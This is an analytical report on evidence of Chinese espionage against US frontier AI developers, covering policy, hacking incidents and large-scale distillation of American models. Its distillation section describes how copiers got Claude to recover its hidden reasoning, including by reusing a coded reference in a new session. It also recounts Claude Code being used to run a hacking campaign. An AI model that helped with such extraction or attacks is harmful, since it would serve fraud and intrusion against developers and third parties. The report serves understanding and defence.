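The plan's new technical standards for high-security data centres would cover only military and intelligence use. Data centres that meet them are supposed to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which Amodei had said would be so difficult. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, welcomed the standards in its *IST Statement on President Trump's AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders*, but objected that private AI companies needed such protection too, since most were unprepared for the most capable states. It had set up a task force with the industry to fill the gap. An AI company could adopt the standards voluntarily, but they would protect its data centres and not what its researchers know.

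Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it appeared and said many of the recommendations reflected its March paper. It gave detailed examples on energy and government adoption of AI, but on protecting AI companies it only praised "security coordination" in general terms. It devoted far more space to objecting that the administration had just reversed course and would let Nvidia sell the H20 to China. Anthropic had specifically asked for restrictions on the H20 in March. By then the administration had also repealed the diffusion rule, which Anthropic had wanted to tighten and OpenAI had wanted to use as the framework for its data-centre safeguards.

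### What had followed by late 2026

The information-sharing centre was still being planned in February 2026, more than six months after the White House announced it. Nick Andersen of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described it as "a pre-decisional memo" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were debating how to divide the leadership between government and industry, and how to avoid duplicating what private groups already did.

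AI companies could already share information about cyber threats without the centre. *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025) reports that CISA published a guidebook in January 2025 for the voluntary exchange of information about AI-related cyber threats. The companies wrote to the White House two months later, so they presumably wanted something more, and Anthropic and OpenAI both asked specifically for classified intelligence.

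Fear of legal trouble can also discourage companies from reporting security incidents. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismantled its system for discussing threats with the operators of critical infrastructure. About 15 months later it set up a replacement, but without the liability protection that had reassured executives, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The replacement is not specific to AI, but an AI company that suspected a theft would have similar worries. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked for "strong protections" for any information that companies gave the government.

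The National Security Agency's Artificial Intelligence Security Center and its partners published security guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems, which HSToday's *NSA's AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* summarises. A company could use it to protect a secret data mixture, but it applies to organisations that use AI in general, and securing a dataset does not prevent an employee from describing how the company chose it.

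President Trump returned to the subject on 2 June 2026 with an executive order called Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Its policy aims include protecting American intellectual property from "adversarial exploitation and theft", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). By then the companies' complaints were mainly about distillation. In his April testimony to the House committee on China, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, had cited statements that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic issued in February.

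The order's main measures address other problems. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearinghouse to strengthen the cybersecurity of government systems and critical infrastructure, a priority on prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and a voluntary framework, due by 1 August, under which developers would engage with the government before releasing a model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the government could have access to the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the partnership's purpose as finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

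Fewer vulnerabilities would make AI companies harder to hack, and prosecutors could use the order's priorities against someone who used AI to break into one. But early access mainly gives the government information about the companies' models. In March 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the government to share information with them too, so that they would know which foreign spies to look out for.

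## What evidence is public that Chinese spies went after these secrets?

In October 2024, five months before Amodei's warning, OpenAI disclosed that suspected Chinese hackers had sent its employees phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a harmful file or giving away a password. This is the clearest public sign that someone in China went after a frontier developer's unpublished methods. A different hacker had stolen design details from OpenAI in 2023, but the company's executives did not think a foreign government was involved. The table lists both incidents and three later ones at Anthropic.

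| Incident | Who acted, and according to whom | What they wanted | What they got from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum, early 2023 | A private individual, according to OpenAI's executives | Unknown | Details of AI designs |
| Phishing of OpenAI's staff, May 2024 | A suspected China-based group, according to OpenAI | Probably unpublished information about generative AI | Nothing, according to OpenAI |
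| Hacking with the help of Claude, September 2025 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | Data from about 30 other organisations | Use of Claude |
| Entry to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, April 2026 | Members of a private chat group, according to Bloomberg | A chance to try the model | Use of Mythos and other unreleased models |
| Suspected entry to Mythos, reported June 2026 | A China-linked group, according to one anonymous source | Unknown | Possibly use of Mythos |

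### The theft from OpenAI's staff forum

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of the company's AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April, but not the public or the FBI. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024, citing two anonymous sources. The Star reprinted the report as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

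The theft closely resembles the RAND team's hypothetical case, in which a training recipe leaks through a staff chat channel. It shows that a hacker can obtain a frontier developer's design information without accessing the weights. Nobody has published what the employees were discussing, so outsiders can't tell whether the hacker got a valuable method or only casual discussion of one.

OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. They had company logs that outsiders lacked, but they have never publicly explained why they believed this. Because they did not call the FBI, they missed a chance to compare the hacker's traces with what the government knew about foreign hackers. Even if the hacker was a private individual, he could have sold what he stole to a foreign government.

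Still, no public evidence contradicts the executives. Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to its board after the breach that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. According to the Times, he was warning about what they could do and did not allege that China was behind this theft. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said it was for leaking other information and called the dismissal political. An OpenAI spokesperson said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

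The executives kept quiet partly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They seem to have seen the loss of design details as the company's own business. Others in the industry were also fairly relaxed about theft. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, told the Times in June 2024 that it would "probably not" be hugely harmful to society if someone else had Anthropic's latest technology. She was talking about danger, not money, so she did not contradict her brother's later remark about $100 million secrets.

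### The phishing emails of May 2024

The hackers who wrote to OpenAI's employees posed as a ChatGPT user with a technical problem and attached a compressed file called "some problems.zip". According to OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), named after the group that OpenAI held responsible, an employee who opened the file would have seen a document listing ChatGPT error messages while it secretly installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets a remote operator run commands on a computer, take screenshots and copy data. That could be enough to steal a training recipe from a researcher with access to one.

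OpenAI learned of the emails in May 2024 from what it called a credible source, whose security team had spotted them. It contacted the employees and found that its filters had blocked the messages to their work accounts. The hackers had also written to personal addresses, which an employer's filters do not normally protect. OpenAI said the attempts failed but did not say specifically what happened to the messages sent to those addresses.

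Proofpoint, an American company that sells email security, reported in its *Security Brief* that the campaign appeared to be aimed at fewer than ten people, all directly connected to one leading American AI organisation. The hackers asked to be put in touch with "technical personnel". Proofpoint concluded that they were probably after non-public information about generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text or images.

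Proofpoint was more cautious about who the hackers were. SugarGh0st is a customised version of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use, and analysts had found traces of Chinese in the group's earlier attacks. Proofpoint had no further intelligence to show that the hackers spoke Chinese, and could not link the attacks to a particular state objective with high confidence. The group's other targets make it more likely that a state was behind the attacks. They included a South Asian government organisation, an American telecommunications company and an international media organisation, which would interest an intelligence service more than a commercial rival of OpenAI.

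The two accounts may not be independent. OpenAI credits Proofpoint for its picture of the email, so Proofpoint may well have been the credible source.

Proofpoint also pointed to a Reuters report of 8 May on American plans to limit China's access to generative AI, and suggested that such limits might drive hackers to steal what they could no longer get openly. But Proofpoint first saw the harmful attachment that same day, so the report itself is very unlikely to have prompted the campaign.

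OpenAI investigated and found ChatGPT accounts that used the same servers as the hackers. The account holders had asked about software vulnerabilities and how to name attachments so that filters would not block them. They had also asked for new versions of a job recruitment message. OpenAI closed the accounts.

*OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (Fiegerman, 2024) connected the disclosure to fears that Beijing wanted sensitive information from the top American AI companies. Amodei could therefore have pointed to a published case at a rival when he said in March 2025 that he was sure people were trying to steal such secrets, and OpenAI could have cited it when it wrote to the White House that month. One blocked attack on fewer than ten people is little evidence of how often spies try, but it supports the weaker half of Amodei's claim, that somebody was trying.

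### Hackers who used Claude

The best-known case has the least to do with stolen methods. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes suspicious activity that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and traced to a group that had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. The hackers were using Anthropic's product, so they needed neither the model's weights nor its training methods. The case would bear directly on the 2025 warnings if one of the technology companies they attacked was a frontier AI developer, but Anthropic has not said that.

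Experts disagreed about Anthropic's report almost at once. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) reports that some respected specialists saw it as a reason to invest in defence immediately, while others had questions. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also describes sceptical critics. Readers had to take more on trust from Anthropic than from Proofpoint, because much of Anthropic's evidence lies in its own account records. Proofpoint had published the digital fingerprints of the SugarGh0st files and the server addresses, so other defenders could look for the same hackers.

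The hackers' decision to work through an American company that could watch them is also a weak reason to doubt that they worked for a state. The group that attacked OpenAI had used ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Russian spies doing much the same with Claude.

Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, accepts that the attacker was Chinese but was unimpressed by the techniques. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) said the attacker had strung together about 20 AI models and used ordinary tools. He said the danger was that AI could keep probing until it found a gap in every layer of a victim's defences.

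Anthropic has since softened its wording. Chhabra told the Senate in December 2025 that the company had "high confidence" that the group was state-sponsored, but Anthropic's September 2026 report refers to a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may be house style, since the report describes other groups the same way. Anthropic stood by its finding about automation and added that every class of attacker it investigated had since adopted similar methods.

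### How outsiders reached Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and restricted it to selected partners because it was so good at finding security flaws. The same day, a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord gained access to it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and had login credentials, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The group built simple websites with the model and did not use it for hacking. A source told Bloomberg that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic was still investigating and had no indication that the group had moved from the contractor's systems into its own.

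Nobody has linked the group to China. But if curious outsiders could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service probably could have too.

The group had found the model by guessing its online address. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that they had learned how Anthropic named its models from data that criminals stole from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. The thieves reportedly took about four terabytes. Mercor handles data from several AI developers, and Meta paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach. Instructions to the people who rate a model's answers can reveal how a developer trains it, so a supplier like Mercor could leak algorithmic secrets even if the developer's own network were secure. It is not publicly known whether the stolen files contained such secrets.

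A more serious suspicion emerged two months later, when the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to restrict Mythos and its public version, Fable 5, to US citizens. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* cites one person familiar with the matter, who said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor could not establish which group it was, how it had got in or how the White House knew. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly gave another reason, saying that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and that Amodei had refused to fix it.

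Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned Chinese access when the two discussed the restrictions, according to Finance.ua's *США ограничили доступ к моделям Anthropic из-за подозрений насчет Китая*. This does not show whether anyone in China had access. Even if someone did, using the model would not have exposed the code behind it.

Some code leaks without any spying. The source code of Claude Code leaked in March 2026. Lohn told the commission that Chinese readers would not have missed a secret routine of a few lines that Anthropic used to "poison" models trained to copy its own.

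### Spying on people around the companies

British and American reports from autumn 2026 show that Chinese intelligence was interested in AI, though the reports concern people outside the frontier developers. On 30 September, Britain's security service MI5 warned that a Chinese organisation had funded academic research on AI and other subjects on behalf of China's state security service. More than 100 UK-based academics had contributed to projects the organisation funded, according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026). Funding research is a slow and mostly open way to learn a method, and academics rarely know the latest training methods of OpenAI or Anthropic.

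The next day Proofpoint described a group it calls TA419, which had been trying since at least 2025 to steal passwords from people at think tanks, universities, defence contractors and law firms. The hackers posed as AI experts, including Lynne Parker, a former senior official in the White House science office. They proposed joint projects, then sent their targets to websites that stole their passwords. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) reports that the targets worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy. A foreign government can learn from such people what Washington plans to do about chips, but not how to train a better model.

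Proofpoint attributed the campaign to China because of the malware, the servers and the choice of targets. The Chinese government has long denied carrying out cyber espionage.

The strongest evidence of insider theft is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a jury found him guilty on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade-secret theft, according to Splice Today. The secrets were about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not how a particular model was made, but the case shows that an employee of a frontier developer could steal valuable AI technology for China's benefit.

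### Jacob Coxon's "90% sure"

Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, made the most sweeping claim about spies inside the companies. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 because he thought both companies were acting irresponsibly. In an interview on the PBD podcast, published by early October, he said that China already had spies inside both, and when the host, Patrick Bet-David, asked how sure he was, he answered "90%".

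Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) gives the fullest account of Coxon's reasons. He said that people inside the companies talked about the subject, sometimes as a joke, though he considered it serious. He also said that the companies did not run background checks on their staff, even though they were developing what could become a superweapon. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* adds that he contrasted them with defence contractors, which must vet their employees strictly and limit the hiring of foreigners.

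Neither point is evidence that the company had a spy. If a chief executive kept warning about Chinese spies, employees would joke about them whether or not there were any. Weak vetting makes it easier for a spy to get in but does not show that one has. Coxon's 90 per cent estimate is best read as an informed guess. He had worked on pretraining, so he knew better than most people what was worth stealing, but he acknowledged that he was not an expert on security procedures.

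Coxon also used the claim to argue against Amodei, who wants to keep China out so that America can use its lead to make AI safe. Coxon thinks the lead is of little use because China can steal whatever it needs, and that if American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy and would slow down too. His argument depends on theft being easy, which is a reason to look for other evidence before accepting his estimate.

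Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Coxon had tried to limit the damage by naming no suspects and saying he did not want a witch hunt. He also made clear that he did not think Mark Chen, an Asian American executive at OpenAI whom Bet-David had mentioned, was a spy. But an accusation that names nobody can still cast suspicion on everyone who seems to fit it. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 per cent of the top AI researchers working in the US came from China and 37 per cent from the US itself. Antena 3 misreported this as almost 40 per cent of the companies' employees being Chinese.

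Coxon and Triolo could both have a point, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each company has 5,000 employees, and that each employee has the same small, independent chance of being a spy. For a 90 per cent chance that both companies have at least one spy, each would need about three on average, or one employee in 1,700. Coxon could then be right even though more than 99.9 per cent of the staff were innocent. If all of a company's spies were among 1,500 employees born in China, it would have to exclude about 500 people for each spy it removed. A foreign intelligence service could also respond by recruiting someone born elsewhere.

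Coxon expects the government to ban Chinese nationals from this work, which he called "a bit sad", because they are his friends. The Star reported in 2024 that federal and California law prevents OpenAI from excluding people because of their nationality, so the government would have to make that decision. The order on Mythos came close to such a ban in June 2026. It would have barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's most powerful models, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone instead.

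Infobae, NDTV and Antena 3 report no reply to Coxon from either company. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, had discussed the general problem in 2024, telling the Times that the company needed the best minds. "It comes with some risks, and we need to figure those out," he said.

Driving foreign researchers away is also risky. Lohn told the commission that American policies that repelled foreigners had helped China recruit talent. Witnesses made similar arguments at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese economic espionage and AI. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some described how decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad measures aimed at China.

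### What companies have to disclose

In 2025, a company that discovered the theft of a training method could usually keep quiet about it. US state breach laws mainly protect people whose personal data is stolen, and a training method contains none. Companies listed on the stock market have to tell investors about cyber incidents they judge material, meaning important to an investor's decisions. This rule covered Google's owner, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private. Even Alphabet, with annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars, might not consider the loss of a $100 million secret material. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and a listing would bring it under the same rule.

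Newer state laws require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. The deadline is 15 days under California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, and will be 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act from January 2027. Both laws focus on model weights and harm to people, so a company would probably not have to report a repeat of the 2023 theft, in which someone copied design details from a staff forum without hurting anyone. The reports also go to state officials, so the public may not hear of a theft that a company does report.

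Lohn dismissed the two laws' requirements as "generic demands for incident reporting". He proposed that Congress set more specific security rules for the largest developers. He suggested that if that proved impossible, CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches, much as the Transportation Security Administration regulates the cybersecurity of pipelines and railways. Nobody had imposed such a duty when he testified in April 2026.

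Companies voluntarily publish a good deal about security, but mostly about what other people do with their products. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven kinds of misuse, including spying, fraud and distillation, but not break-ins at Anthropic itself. OpenAI's account of the phishing also appeared in a report about misuse, because the hackers had ChatGPT accounts. If they had used another company's chatbot, OpenAI might never have mentioned the emails.

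### What silence proves

The phishing case means that at least one attempt on OpenAI is public. Amodei was sure that people were trying to steal secrets, but he has not described an attempt on Anthropic, his own company. Anthropic is therefore a better test of how much silence about attempts should count against a leader's warning.

How much a lack of public evidence counts against spying depends on how likely an attempt would have been to become public. To use invented numbers, someone might start out 80 per cent confident that spies had tried to steal Anthropic's methods, as if spies had targeted 80 of 100 companies in the same position. If one case in ten becomes public, 8 of the 80 are known and 72 remain hidden. Adding the 20 companies that nobody targeted gives 92 with no public case, of which 72, or 78 per cent, were targets, so the estimate barely changes. If seven cases in ten become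 public, only 24 of the 44 companies with no public case were targets, and the estimate falls to 55 per cent.

The known cases can't show which of these rates is more realistic, because any count omits the cases that stayed secret. But they suggest that the rate differs by method. Proofpoint could detect the phishing because its customers pay it to filter their email. Nobody filters conversations, so the absence of other known phishing attacks is more informative than the absence of known spies among employees, whom RAND's specialists feared most.

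AI companies may also be worse than other companies at noticing espionage. Lohn described many of them as upstarts with little experience of sophisticated spying. A company that does notice a theft may keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the 2023 theft, which its staff knew of for about 15 months before the public did. So the companies' silence in March 2025 was very weak evidence against a recent theft. It is somewhat stronger evidence in December 2026, because a theft from early 2025 would have had longer to come out.

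The starting figure of 80 per cent also matters, and China's record supports a high one. Lohn cited the Operation Aurora attacks of 2009, in which Chinese hackers stole intellectual property from American technology giants, and the government programmes that have lured specialists to China. But he argued that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. Chinese developers were mainly trying to spread cheap models that were good enough, while American companies raced to build the most capable ones. Beijing blocked American AI services and had discouraged Chinese companies from buying even the American chips that Washington allowed them.

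He thought the motives were growing by 2026, partly because models like Mythos had become useful for hacking and China could not simply buy access. But his argument applies more to finished models than to algorithmic secrets. A developer with few chips and low prices already had reason in 2025 to want a method that cuts the cost of training.

The lack of publicly confirmed cases is stronger evidence against large-scale theft than against a single theft. Suppose each successful theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, which is again an invented figure. One theft would stay hidden 90 per cent of the time. If the chances were independent, ten thefts would all stay hidden about 35 per cent of the time, and thirty only about 4 per cent. A few well-placed spies could therefore easily have escaped notice. It is harder to believe that China was taking methods from American developers month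 after month without one publicly confirmed case, unless it relied almost entirely on routes that neither the companies nor the government could see.

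## Is copying a model's answers the espionage they warned of?

AI companies can watch distillation as it happens, because a rival training on a model's answers usually has to get them through the company's own servers. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale, and have published far more about it than anyone has about Chinese spies stealing training methods. Officials and journalists often call distillation theft or even espionage, which makes it sound like proof of Amodei's March 2025 warning.

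### How distillation works

The copier first needs access to the stronger model. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so developers there use resellers, known as "transfer stations", which forward their requests through accounts registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' traffic.

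The copier then sends questions in bulk, often tens of thousands of variations on a narrow task such as analysing data. It saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model, called the student, to predict the rest. With enough examples, the student begins to answer new questions in a similar way to the original model.

The set of copied answers can be small. Head Topics' *Chinese AI Firms Use US Models to Train Domestic Rivals* describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, whose researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, which produced 10,750 bilingual examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

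Answers that include the reasoning are more useful, because the student model can learn the steps as well as the result. Developers therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and copiers look for ways to recover it. DeepSeek's prompts told Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step. Claude's replies also carry a coded reference that lets Anthropic's servers look up the full reasoning later in the conversation. Anthropic later found that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into text.

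A copier can also have the stronger model grade the student model's work. The student attempts a task, Claude scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and the copier uses the scores to train the student through reinforcement learning.

None of this gives the copier the stronger model's weights or code, or reveals how its developer chose the data, set up the reinforcement learning or divided its compute. A company that stole those methods could use them on its next model, but one that only distils has to collect new answers whenever the stronger model improves. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The copier also still needs chips, and distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation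 published in The Straits Times.

But distillation can partly substitute for knowing a secret method. A developer that does not know how Anthropic trains Claude to reason can get some of the benefit by training its own model on the reasoning that Claude produces.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

In January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek might have distilled its models, but it did not make those signs public. It gave more detail in a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026. According to The News, OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been used to get around its access restrictions through outside services that hid where the requests came from. It also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically.

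OpenAI inferred from these observations about access that DeepSeek was using the outputs to train the successor to R1. That is plausible, since it is hard to see why else a developer would collect them this way. OpenAI blamed DeepSeek and its employees, and Taipei Times (2026) quotes its complaint about "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work. The Washington think tank FDD used the harsher word "stole" in the title of its brief, *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026).

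On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (an exchange is a request and its answer). DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for less than one per cent, and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could matter, because the Shanghai researchers used fewer than 11,000 examples.

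Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution because it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans. This is more evidence than Amodei offered for any of his remarks about spies. But Anthropic described its logs without publishing them, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them.

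Anthropic had weaker evidence for its claim that the three companies' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. It could count the requests, but to measure how much the answers helped, it would have needed to compare the finished models with versions trained without those answers.

In September 2026, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them. The table sets these beside the February figures.

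| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
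| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| SenseTime | – | No count |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning before answering. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

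The counts do not measure how much each company learned. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up reasoning the company had already collected. Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but the rest were closer to unauthorised resale.

The resellers' varied customers also make it harder to tell who sent a request. University professors, students, programmers and hobbyists all use transfer stations, as Lawfare points out, so a request that arrives through one may not come from an AI company. Anthropic found that some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

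In a few cases Anthropic could see what a company did with Claude's answers. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project, then launch and monitor the training runs. That is much stronger evidence of training than the number of requests. SenseTime had also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, so Anthropic might not have noticed anything unusual when those conversations took place.

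Anthropic blamed companies in both reports. In February it said that some foreign developers were subject to Chinese Communist Party control, but it did not say that the party had ordered any of the campaigns.

### What the US government added

The White House took up the complaint on 23 April 2026, when Michael Kratsios, whose office Anthropic and OpenAI had written to a year earlier, released a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. He wrote that the copies could seem comparable to the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that their makers could remove safety measures, according to ASIS International. He acknowledged that the copies lacked the originals' full abilities.

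That concession appears in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), which also says that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks. Sending questions through a fraudulent account is deceptive, but quite different from breaking into the network where a company keeps its code.

The State Department then sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the companies Anthropic had accused in February, according to TechRadar.

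On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the government's most detailed account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and listed the models each company had used and the skills it sought.

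The agencies say that DeepSeek drew on 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later. But the original versions had caused the alarm in Washington, and of the models on the list, DeepSeek could have used only the older GPT models to train those.

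This also weakens the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which they call misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had reported only the cost of the final training run, and the agencies do not estimate what the missing data was worth. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) also notes that the agencies offer no cost accounting of their own.

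The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that allows commercial use. A developer can distil that model without a fake account or a transfer station, so including it doesn't add to the evidence of wrongdoing.

The agencies are not fully independent sources either. Their accounts of MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and of DeepSeek's reasoning prompts closely match what Anthropic had published in February. They also added new material, such as StepFun's use of pooled employee accounts and lists of Google and xAI models, so they probably had information from other companies or their own investigations. But readers cannot tell which claims the government checked itself.

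The agencies' boldest claim about the six companies is that distillation is the "critical core" of how they develop models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But billions of tokens could be a crucial or a modest part of a company's training data, depending on what else the company used and at what stage it used the tokens.

### Was the Chinese state involved?

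The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not allege that Beijing had ordered or organised the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* noted that this wording was much more guarded than the technical detail around it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that Chinese leaders "tacitly encouraged" the practice, which is a stronger claim because a government can know what its companies are doing without encouraging it.

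In November, Reuters reported that it had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that Beijing was promoting distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. This is some evidence of state encouragement. But distillation is an ordinary technique that American developers also use to make smaller versions of their own models, so promoting it does not amount to telling companies to buy access to Claude through false accounts.

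Some of what Anthropic found suggests that the state was not supervising the campaigns closely. Anthropic judged that one of the Moonshot customers whose requests reached Claude was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This user had uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military facilities. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers who were building a case management system for a Chinese police force. An intelligence service in charge of these operations would hardly have let such material go to an American company. Officials may still have known about the distillation without knowing that the companies were also sending Claude their customers' data.

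### How China and the companies replied

China's Commerce Ministry defended distillation as common practice. It also objected that American security agencies were treating the interests of individual companies as national security, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*. The ministry called the geographical restrictions in some American companies' user agreements unfair. It did not address the fraudulent accounts. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that the ministry warned of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

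Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, the US Commerce Department warned Chinese regulators that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation but said it was open to acting against real theft, a US official told Reuters. It made no concrete commitments.

None of the six companies replied to The Next Web's request for comment. DeepSeek had partly denied copying a year earlier, in documents published with its R1 paper in Nature in September 2025. It said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that the web pages used to train its base model could have contained AI-written text. The denial does not cover the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic described in 2026.

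The ministry also accused the US of double standards, saying that American developers' own reports show they extensively distil Chinese models. But an American company that distils an open Chinese model usually has permission, which weakens the comparison. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights for others to use, whereas Anthropic bars companies in China from using Claude at all.

Critics of the American companies have a better argument about training data. As CyberScoop notes, artists, authors and media organisations are suing frontier developers for training on their work without permission. A company that trained its models on millions of other people's books is in a weak position to argue that training on another model's output is theft.

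In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled in a copyright case that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a library was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. By the same logic, a Chinese developer might defend training on Claude's answers but not using stolen credit cards to get them. A copyright ruling does not settle whether distillation is legal, but it suggests that the companies' strongest complaint is about the fraud used to get the answers.

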